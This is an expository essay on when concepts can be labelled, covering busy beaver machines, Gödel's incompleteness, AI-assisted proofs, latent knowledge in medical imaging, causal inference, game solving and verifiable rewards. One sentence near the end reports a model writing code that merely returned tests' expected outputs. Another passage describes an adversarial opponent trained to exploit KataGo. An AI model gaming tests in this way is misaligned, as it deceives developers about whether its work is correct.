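Experts repeatedly underestimated how far this list would go. In 1963 Radó considered the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof twenty years later, after examining printouts of the last few machines until he was satisfied that none would stop. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had already found the machine that takes 47,176,870 steps in 1989, but one of the machines that nobody understood might still have turned out to run longer before stopping.

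Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved Brady wrong. They belong to an online collaboration, mostly of people without academic posts, that set out to label every five-state machine. By leaving out machines that differ only in ways that can't affect the result, they reduced the total to 181,385,789. The halting machines were easy to label, since they all stop within fifty million steps. For each of the others, they had to prove that the machine never halts. Most of their programs do this by finding a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that no step can lead out of.

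No single program of this kind can work for every machine, so the collaborators wrote many and ran the machines through them in sequence. Thirteen machines still needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually settles into a repeating pattern, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. A computer simulating a billion billion steps a second would take around 10²⁶ years to reach that point, so nobody could have found the pattern by simulating the machine step by step.

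With six states, even some machines that halt run too long to simulate. Blanchard and colleagues report that S(6) is larger than 2↑↑↑5, in a notation for repeated exponentiation. That number is a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, and the number of twos in it is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Even the much smaller bound from 2022 had more digits than there are atoms in the universe (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In June 2025, an anonymous contributor called mxdys, who also wrote the computer-checked proof for five states, set the current record by finding a machine that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before it halts.

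Machines that nobody can label are a more serious obstacle. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 six-state machines were still undecided on 30 October 2026. The best known is Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on a simple sequence of numbers. The sequence starts at 8, and each later number is one and a half times the one before, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at any point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. The numbers seem to be odd about half the time, which makes it overwhelmingly likely that Antihydra runs for ever. Nobody has proved that it does, and the wiki lists it as "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously".

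Even with an exact description of what a machine does, we may not be able to tell whether it halts. The Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) describes an AI system, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, that found and proved rules for the behaviour of 11 other six-state machines. The rules cover many steps at a time, much as the arithmetic does for Antihydra. No one yet knows whether any of the 11 machines halts.

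### Provable and true

Truth for statements about whole numbers has a recursive definition much like the one for winning at chess. A statement such as "7 × 13 = 91" is true if the calculation comes out right. "There is a number x such that…" is true if the rest of the statement holds for at least one number, and "for every number x…" is true if the rest holds for all of them. The statement "There are infinitely many primes" works like a game with two moves. An opponent names any number, and the defender must reply with a larger prime. The statement is true if the defender can always do so. A chess player has only finitely many moves to consider, but these players choose from infinitely many numbers, so a procedure that tried every move would never finish.

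Mathematicians avoid infinite searches by proving statements. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check whether a given text is a proof. Provability in a fixed system is therefore semi-decidable. A program can generate every possible text in order of length and check each one, stopping if it finds a proof of the statement and running forever if there is none.

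A program that searches for proofs could decide whether any statement is true if the formal system proved every true statement and no false ones. It would look for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and would eventually find one of them. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that no formal system for arithmetic proves every true statement and no false ones. He constructed a statement that in effect means "this statement cannot be proved", but Turing's result gives a shorter proof of much the same conclusion.

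Gödel's method of coding texts as numbers turns "program P never halts" into a statement about whole numbers. If a formal system proved every true statement of this form and no false ones, we could decide whether any program halts by alternately running a step of the program and generating one of the system's proofs. Eventually, either the program would halt or a proof that it never halts would appear. But no procedure can decide halting for every program. So for any formal system that proves only true statements, some program runs forever without the system being able to prove that it does.

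Truth in arithmetic is not even semi-decidable. Suppose a program could eventually confirm every true statement. We could run it on a statement and its negation side by side, and exactly one run would finish, because exactly one of the two is true. Truth would then be decidable, and so would the halting problem, which is known to be undecidable.

The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that arithmetical truth is even harder to decide than halting. "This program halts" translates into a formula of arithmetic, but no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the coded versions of the true statements. If one did, Gödel's coding would make it possible to write a statement that is true exactly when the formula does not pick it out, a contradiction. So even someone who could look up the answer to every halting question would have no general procedure for deciding arithmetical truth. The recursive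 definition at the start of this subsection is still valid, but it has to be stated in a richer language, such as that of set theory.

If Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a short list of axioms that suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics, is consistent, it cannot determine every busy beaver number S(n). It is possible to build a Turing machine that goes through all the proofs in ZF and halts if one of them ends in the contradiction 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZF cannot prove that this machine never halts. ZF also cannot prove the value of S(n) for machines of that size, because running the machine for S(n) steps without its halting would then complete a proof that it never halts.

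Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built such a machine with 7,910 states, using a related but different statement. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the improvements since then, down to 432 states in August 2025. In October 2026 a handful of enthusiasts, most of them working with AI models, cut the number to 215 within ten days. So ZF can prove the value of S(5) but not S(215), and Aaronson has conjectured that it first fails at 20 states or fewer.

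Someone could still know whether the 215-state machine halts. Anyone who is confident that ZF is consistent should be equally confident that the machine runs for ever, and this is easy to prove in a system that adds the consistency of ZF as an axiom. Unlike truth in arithmetic, provability always depends on the choice of system.

### One board, one program, one statement

All these theorems are about infinite families of questions. They don't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 chessboard, because EXPTIME-completeness describes how the work grows as boards get larger. If one program just prints "White wins from the starting position" and another just prints "White doesn't", one of them is correct, and it runs almost instantly. Nobody knows which one because chess hasn't been solved, not because programs are unable to compute the answer.

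Counting positions, rather than complexity theory, gives us good reason to think that the 8 × 8 question is infeasible by brute force. A computer that visited a billion billion positions a second would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ years to visit all the legal ones. This estimate doesn't apply to methods that don't visit every position, and computers have already solved some smaller games.

In the board game Hex, players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and the game can't end in a draw. Deciding who can win from an arbitrary position on a large board is NP-hard. But the empty board, one of the positions people care about most, is among the easiest to label, because the first player can win at every size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never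 does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible. This argument doesn't identify a winning move.

The theorems also concern worst cases, and may have little to do with typical ones. Undecidability means that every procedure fails on some program, though not necessarily on many. Among the five-state machines that don't simply loop, a refined version of a technique from 2003 decided more than 99.87%. A procedure that can return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "don't know" can always be right when it gives one of the first two answers. Turing's argument shows only that such a procedure must sometimes return "don't know".

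The theorems also don't show that any particular statement is impossible to settle, as the Riemann hypothesis illustrates. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that this function is zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is ½. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the primes are spread.

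Mathematicians have known what the Riemann hypothesis says for 167 years, but not whether it is true. In 2002, Jeffrey Lagarias proved it equivalent to an inequality about divisors that can be stated without complex numbers. Let Hₙ be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n, the divisors of n add up to no more than Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln Hₙ. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.32. Anyone with a calculator can check the inequality for one number, but checking numbers one at a time can't prove the hypothesis because there are infinitely many of them.

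The Riemann hypothesis can be restated as a question about halting, because a program can test one number after another and stop at the first failure. The program runs forever exactly if the hypothesis is true. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state Turing machine that runs this kind of test, and a 25-state machine for Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Until recently, someone asked to label the 744-state machine as halting or not halting could only have guessed. The hypothesis was also the sort of sentence that Dummett called undecidable, since nobody had a method that was sure to settle it.

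On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was valid and that it proved the right statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described a formal version of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so it was defined precisely enough for a computer before anyone could say whether it was true.

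A program that generated every text in order of length would in theory have found this proof, but only after generating more texts than any computer could ever produce. Alpöge and Claude found it by working out ideas. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that even a much shorter version, which colleagues at Anthropic posted five days later, has about 76,000 lines. The mathematician James Maynard said that no human being yet fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So people understood the hypothesis before they knew whether it was true, and learned that it was true before they understood why.

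Even experts had little idea how close the answer was. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026) that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. Like Brady's prediction about five-state machines, his expectation was a judgement about what people would manage to prove and was not based on a theorem about undecidability.

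The 744-state machine can now be labeled as one that never halts. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because a proof about one machine is not a procedure for deciding whether every machine halts. The proof doesn't help determine whether Antihydra halts, for example.

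## Which concepts need observations or experiments that people cannot make?

Mathematicians know Antihydra's rules completely and lack only a proof. For many other concepts, people need observations or experiments before they can label an instance.

Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Gottfried Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from where they had calculated. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use this case to explain two terms. A fact is observable for someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent for anyone who doesn't. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Galle used the telescope. He had better equipment than the others, but he understood the word "planet"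 no better than they did.

A label that one person can't supply may therefore be easy to get elsewhere, for example from a hospital's existing records. Other labels take several years and a lot of money to obtain, and for some concepts no experiment could ever produce the label.

### Labels from a record

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They can't tell from the picture whether the patient is a man or a woman, but they can usually find this in the patient's record. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) used such records to label about 1.78 million photographs from 284,335 patients in a British research study and an American eye-screening service. They trained neural networks on the labelled photographs and tested them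 on photographs from about 13,000 other patients.

The networks identified sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that in 97% of randomly chosen pairs of one man's eye and one woman's eye, the network rates the man's eye as more likely to be male, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues gave people much the same test. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the man's eye in each pair. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A group of 31 people with no experience of such pictures scored 52.0%.

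Researchers took longer to find out what the networks were responding to. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that mattered most, and for sex these maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller networks trained for the purpose, and a map can only locate a cue, not identify it.

Delavari and colleagues used such maps to form hypotheses. They trained their own network, studied pictures of what it responded to, and listed 14 measurable differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine of these held up in 100 new photographs, and five held up again in another 400. Men's retinal blood vessels have a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and cover more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc is also darker in men.

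These differences are small. The men's eyes had an average of 349 junctions and the women's 333, with a standard deviation of more than 50 in each group, so the number of junctions in a single eye is very weak evidence of the person's sex. Still, about 15 minutes of instruction and practice raised the ophthalmologists' score to 65.9% and the novices' to 66.2%. The instruction sheet for chick sexing worked the same way, though its cue was much stronger.

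People who know the five differences still do far worse than Poplin's networks. Ipek Oruc, who led the research, thinks the gap means there are more differences to discover, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. Another group combined measurements that ophthalmologists already knew how to make, such as the shape of the optic disc and the path of an artery, and got an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults (*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*). In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

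People could train the networks without knowing the cue, because the records supplied labels in bulk. Delavari and colleagues trained their network on only 3,306 pictures, and its AUC was 0.73 on one set of test pictures and 0.66 on another. A study with about 174,000 pictures reached an AUC of 0.93. The studies used different pictures and methods, so the number of labels may not explain the whole difference.

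### What the X-ray networks detect

In the X-ray studies, people had correct labels but couldn't see the cue that predicts them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict from an X-ray whether the patient had described themselves as Black, White or Asian. They reported AUCs from 0.91 to 0.99 on a task that, they wrote, radiologists widely believed was almost impossible. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), lists more than 800,000 chest X-rays from about 244,000 patients. Networks trained on one of the three main collections scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for Black patients in the other two.

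Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category, and use the patient's own report as the label. That report is closer to the definition than anything in the image, so a doctor who could see more detail would still not have found the patient's race in the bones.

They then looked for the cue and didn't find it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patient's diagnoses at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. The networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They beat chance even with images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, which can show little anatomy. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, pursued the idea that the information lies in the shades of grey rather than in the body's structure.

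*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the technical settings for taking and processing an X-ray influence the networks' predictions of race, partly because of biases in the original image collections. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) lists the position from which the X-ray is taken among the major contributors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks reading heart ultrasounds could predict age and sex at new hospitals but did much worse on race, apparently because they relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

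Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *RadDiff*, concluding that models separate racial groups by how the images were taken and not by anatomy. They used an AI system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. On test cases where radiologists had already confirmed the right answer, the system's top description scored only 47%, so its explanation of the racial differences is more a hypothesis than a finding. That explanation also has to account for Gichoya and colleagues' earlier result that their networks kept working when the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. Image settings probably explain part of the networks' success, but nobody has yet explained all of it.

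Suppose a network has really learned to recognise how some hospitals X-ray some of their patients. Its labels will be accurate where that practice holds and wrong elsewhere, and a radiologist looking at the pictures won't notice the change. But anyone with access to the next hospital's records can compare them with the network's answers, so records are useful for testing a model as well as for training it.

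Records can also reveal information in a network trained for something else. Banerjee and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a disease-detection network and trained a new last layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86. This doesn't prove that the original network used race to diagnose disease. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, diagnostic networks encode race to about the same degree as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs.

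### The same data, but unreadable

The ophthalmologists had the same photographs as the network but could not read something in them, so better access to the data would not have helped.

Friedl and colleagues describe a similar case with a drone that carries a camera and a LiDAR sensor. LiDAR measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. A pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds has travelled about 30 metres, so the object that reflected it is about 15 metres away. Many thousands of pulses produce a cloud of points in space. The drone's operator receives all of these points but can't make sense of the raw data, while the drone's AI system may use it to make good estimates of the objects' sizes and distances. The objects' real sizes are latent for both the operator and the AI system, because both have only sensor readings to go on, but the AI system is better at inferring the sizes from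 them.

People can also get a label in this case by having a program draw the points as a picture, by measuring the object with a tape measure, or by looking at the camera feed if nobody has tampered with the camera. But if the drone is flying through a collapsed mine, nobody can go in and measure the object. People then can't get this label, even though the concept of being two metres wide hasn't changed.

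### Labels that arrive late

Nobody can tell whether a drug works just by looking at its molecule. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 trials are large, late-stage tests that usually come just before a decision on approval. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, quotes the lead investigator's estimate that approval will take three to four years if things go well.

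Everyone involved can already say what it would mean for the drug rentosertib to work. The trial's planners have to write down in advance which measurement will count and how much better the treated patients must do. But they can't label the drug as working or not working until they have the trial's results, which will give them a label for only that one drug. The label may also be wrong, because researchers commonly design trials to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and a 10% or 20% risk of missing a real one.

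Labels like these are too scarce for the methods that worked on retinal photographs. Poplin and colleagues ran into this problem in the same study when they tried to predict who would have a serious event such as a heart attack within five years of the photograph. They had to wait for those events to happen and ended up with 631, of which 150 were among the patients they kept for testing. The network's AUC was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74). For sex, the interval in the same test group was 0.966 to 0.971. The AUC may be lower for future events because the retina contains less information about them than about sex, but the interval is much wider because there were so few events.

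People often save time by measuring something that changes sooner. A researcher who can't wait to see whether patients live longer might check whether their lungs hold more air after three months. This produces labels quickly, but for a different concept. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. A large American trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took the placebo.

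### Effects on one patient

A successful trial shows that a drug works on average, but no trial can directly show whether it worked for a particular patient.

Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with the drug, and Y(0) the same patient's outcome over the same period without it. The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The definition is only a subtraction, but a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so people can record only one of the two numbers. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

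The table below describes four imaginary patients as an all-knowing observer would see them. A 1 means the patient's lungs are stable after a year, and a 0 means they have got worse.

| Patient | Y(1), with the drug | Y(0), without it | Effect | What a trial records if Ana and Ben get the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | +1 | Drug, stable |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | Drug, stable |
| Carl | 0 | 1 | −1 | No drug, stable |
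| Dina | 1 | 0 | +1 | No drug, worse |

The drug helps Ana and Dina, harms Carl and makes no difference to Ben, so the average effect is (1 + 0 − 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.25. If researchers randomly pick two of the four to receive it and get Ana and Ben, both treated patients are stable and so is one of the two untreated patients, so the estimated effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Of the six possible pairs, three give an estimate of 0.5 and three give 0, so the estimates average 0.25, the true average effect. Any single estimate from four patients is poor, but with thousands of patients, nearly every random split gives a result close to the true average.

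Without randomisation, doctors might always give the drug to Ben and Carl, who would have been stable anyway. The result would then be 0.5 every time, and repeating the study on more patients like these would not correct the error.

Even a perfect estimate of the drug's average effect leaves the individual labels unknown. Ana and Ben both took the drug and are both stable, so they look identical in the trial's records, but the drug helped only Ana. Adding more patients would not reveal which ones the drug helped. Suppose that in an enormous trial, 60% of treated patients are stable and 40% of untreated ones. The results would be the same whether the drug helps 20% of people and harms nobody, or helps 60% and harms the other 40%.

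Giving Ana the drug one year and withholding it the next would show the drug's effect on her only if nothing else about her changed. Doctors do run trials like this for some long-term conditions, and they can be informative if the illness stays much the same and the drug's effect wears off. But lung scarring tends to get worse over time, so Ana's two years would not be comparable. No such comparison is possible for an outcome that can happen only once, such as death.

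Researchers can also fill in some labels by assuming that the drug never harmed anybody. A treated patient who got worse would then have got worse without the drug too, so its effect on that patient must have been zero. But this assumption can produce wrong labels. If Carl had taken the drug, researchers would have given him an effect of 0 when the true effect was −1, and nothing in his record would have revealed the mistake.

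Nobody could ever have observed both of Ana's outcomes, whereas enough observers could have counted the sneezes on 3 May 1300 and settled whether the day was sneezy. A follower of Dummett might doubt that there is any fact about how a treated patient would have fared untreated. The statistics don't depend on whether there is such a fact, because the average outcomes of the two groups are observable.

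### What training can use

Friedl and colleagues point out that developers train a model by scoring its answers, and that the score cannot depend directly on anything that is latent for the developers. Developers may still be able to train on labels in the ordinary way when a supervisor cannot label cases by eye, because they may be able to observe the answers by other means. No ophthalmologist could have labelled the retinal photographs by sex, but the developers could score every answer because the records gave each patient's sex. Developers can also score answers about LiDAR scans of places where somebody can measure the objects.

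Developers can also, in principle, use ordinary training for questions like whether a drug works, though each label may take years to get and be very expensive. If they need more labels than they can get this way, they have to use labels for something easier to measure.

Developers can't train a model on labelled individual treatment effects, because no such labels exist. They can instead train it to predict outcomes, using treated patients to learn about Y(1) and untreated patients to learn about Y(0). Subtracting the predicted Y(0) from the predicted Y(1) estimates the average effect among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and a further randomised trial can check that average. But if Ana and Ben have the same age, scans and medical history, the model will produce the same estimate for both. Even if a better model correctly predicted that the drug helped Ana and did nothing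 for Ben, its developers could not verify the prediction.

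## When can a definition be turned into a procedure that produces labels?

Unlike the drug's effect on Ana, which no record will ever show, whether a position is won in a board game such as chess follows from the rules. A computer can therefore apply the rules without needing observations or anyone's opinion of the position. If a game has few enough positions, the computer can label all of them correctly. Mathematicians and programmers also get labels from definitions, mainly by writing the definitions precisely enough for a program to check proofs about them.

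### Counting up from zero

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Three rules define which piles are wins for the player whose turn it is:

- An empty pile is a loss, because the opponent has just taken the last counter.
- A pile is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent with a losing pile.
- A pile is a loss if every move leaves the opponent with a winning pile.

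Someone can understand these rules without knowing whether a pile of 21 counters is a win. But each pile's label depends only on the labels of smaller piles, so we can label them in order, starting from zero.

| Counters | Piles a move can leave | Label for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Loss |
| 1 | 0 | Win: take 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | Win: take 2 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | Win: take 3 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1 | Loss |
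| 5 | 4, 3, 2 | Win: take 1 |
| 6 | 5, 4, 3 | Win: take 2 |
| 7 | 6, 5, 4 | Win: take 3 |
| 8 | 7, 6, 5 | Loss |

Four counters is a losing position because every move leaves one, two or three, and the opponent takes them all. Eight is also a losing position because every move leaves five, six or seven, which the opponent can reduce to four.

The losing piles so far are the multiples of four, and this pattern continues for all larger piles. Taking one, two or three counters from a multiple of four can't leave another multiple of four. From any other pile, a player can leave a multiple of four by taking the remainder after dividing by four. So a pile of 21 is a win, and the winning move is to take one counter.

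This gives two labelling procedures for the same concept. Filling in the table takes a step for every pile, but it comes straight from the definition and requires no insight. Dividing by four is almost instant, even for a pile of a million, but somebody had to notice the pattern and prove it.

### Chess tables

Nobody has found a rule for chess like the rule of four, and the theorem about n × n boards suggests that no quick rule works in general. Filling in the table still works when only a few pieces remain on the board.

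Unlike in the counter game, chess pieces can return to where they were, so the positions have no natural order from small to large, and a game can end in a draw. The program therefore works backward from the checkmates in rounds, like the marking procedure for White's winning positions. For each position without a known winning move, it counts the moves it has not yet shown to give the opponent a win. When the count reaches zero, it labels the position a loss. Any position it can't label a win or a loss is a draw. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, which the program looks up in tables it has already built.

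In 2012, a team at Moscow State University completed tables for chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Volunteers finished a more compact set, called Syzygy, in 2018. It covers about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions in some 18 terabytes. Both sets leave out positions where a player may still castle. Enthusiasts have since computed some of the eight-piece tables.

In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs 549 moves to force mate against the best defence. No grandmaster could have labelled this position just by looking. The Moscow tables list it as a win, but they were computed without the fifty-move rule, which would let the defender claim a draw in a tournament. The Syzygy tables have a separate label for wins that this rule turns into draws. The Moscow programmers calculated correctly, but they labelled a slightly different concept from the one tournament players use.

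Storage and computing time stop the tables from growing much further. Adding a seventh piece to the Syzygy tables increased their storage more than a hundredfold, from about 150 gigabytes. Chess has around 10³⁰ times as many legal positions as the seven-piece tables cover.

### Solving only the start

Labelling just the starting position of a game takes less work than labelling every position. Suppose a game lasts 20 turns, 10 for each side, and the player to move always has 10 legal moves. That makes 10²⁰ possible games. To prove that White can at least draw, we need to consider every Black move but only one good White reply each time, so 10¹⁰ games are enough. Another 10¹⁰ can prove the same for Black, and the two proofs together show that the game is a draw.

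Someone still has to find the good moves, and a program can do this by guessing. A bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false result, because the program checks every reply the opponent could make.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta used this approach to prove in 2007 that checkers is a draw, after computations that began in 1989. They worked backward to build tables for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the starting position until they reached positions in the tables. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the researchers never labelled most of them. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa showed that Othello, with roughly 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw.

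Even if a proof for chess needed only the square root of the number of legal positions, that would still be about 2 × 10²² positions, around two hundred million times the roughly 10¹⁴ calculations in the checkers proof.

### Self-play

A program can also learn from the rules of a game by playing against itself. The rules determine the result of each finished game, so nobody has to label it by hand. But the result of one game between fallible players may differ from the result with best play.

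Suppose both players in the counter game pick their moves at random. A player with one counter left always wins, and a player with two or three wins half the time. From four counters, taking one or two therefore wins half the time and taking three always loses, so the player to move wins a third of the games, (½ + ½ + 0) / 3. With best play, the player to move from four counters loses, so a label based on the result of one random game will be wrong a third of the time.

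These unreliable labels can still improve the players. From five counters, taking one wins two thirds of the random games, and taking two or three wins half of them. A player who favours the moves with better results will take one, which is correct, and will find the right moves from six and seven in the same way. Once both players have learned to take everything when three or fewer counters remain, whoever faces four loses every time, so the labels for four become correct too.

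DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in this way, using the rules but no human games. A neural network took a position and returned a probability for each move and a value v between −1 for an expected loss and 1 for an expected win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore several hundred continuations. Training then moved the network's probabilities closer to those produced by the search. It also moved v closer to the game's result z (−1, 0 or 1) by reducing the squared error (z − v)². If the network valued a position at 0.4 and the player to move went on to win, the error was 0.6² = 0.36. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6.

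AlphaZero's values are excellent estimates, but unlike the values in a solved game, they aren't guaranteed to be correct. In the counter game, the players' mistakes disappeared because they kept reaching every position. In Go, self-play covers only a tiny fraction of the positions, and a program may never reach those that would expose a weakness. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found such positions for KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero and far stronger than any human. They trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, largely by getting KataGo to misjudge whether a large ring of its own stones was safe. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games.

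### Proofs and tests as rewards

A program can check a finished proof much as it can check a finished game. The programming language Lean does this with a small piece of code called the kernel, which tests each step against basic logical axioms. Lean has had bugs. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

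A proof checker is useful for training AI systems. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes how they learn to write better Lean code by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Suppose an accepted proof scores 1 and a rejected one 0. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. If a model tries to prove a theorem 16 times and Lean accepts four of the proofs, the average score is 0.25. One common method credits each attempt with its difference from the average, so the accepted proofs get +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the accepted proofs more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

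The supervisor doesn't need to be able to find the proof, or even follow it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. An accepted proof shows that the statement is provable, but the statement may still be true if a proof is rejected, because only that attempt has failed.

Software developers more often use tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. Tests take little effort but cover only those inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Training a model to pass tests also rewards programs that pass for the wrong reason. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that just returned the tests'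 expected outputs.

A test or a proof also needs somebody to say what the program should do. An Anthropic experiment on known bugs in four open-source projects gives some idea of how much this matters. Each bug broke a rule that the software was supposed to follow. The grader ran the model's input on the program before and after the repair and looked for a different result, so no researcher had to judge whether the model had found a bug. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. When the researchers also gave it the broken rule, it found 20 by reviewing the code and 21 by trying to write proofs.

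Part of that improvement must come from the hint, because a large program has many rules and telling the model which one to examine also tells it roughly where to look. But a model that can find 21 out of 21 violations of stated rules can evidently recognise a violation.

In some tasks, a program can write the rule itself. The verification company Theorem needed to grade translations from Rocq into Lean, both of which are languages for writing proofs. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system that automatically generates, from the Rocq code, a theorem that any correct translation has to satisfy, then uses that theorem to grade the model's translation and proof. This works because the original code already defines what the translation should do, so a translation that gets full marks will also reproduce any mistake in the original.

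### What computers checked in 2026

Checking proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem has always been hard. In 1908, a German prize for a proof attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, mathematicians took two months to find the gap in it, and he took another year to repair it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running a version of Claude rewrote a simplified form of the repaired proof in Lean. This took 11 days in August 2026, 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

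Lean's acceptance alone would not have been enough, because people can add assumptions to a Lean proof or leave gaps in it by writing "sorry" where a proof is missing. Lean gives a warning for "sorry" but continues. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that the finished proof has no such gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate comparator program confirmed that the final theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

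Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). Mathematicians had correctly labelled the theorem "proved" since 1995.

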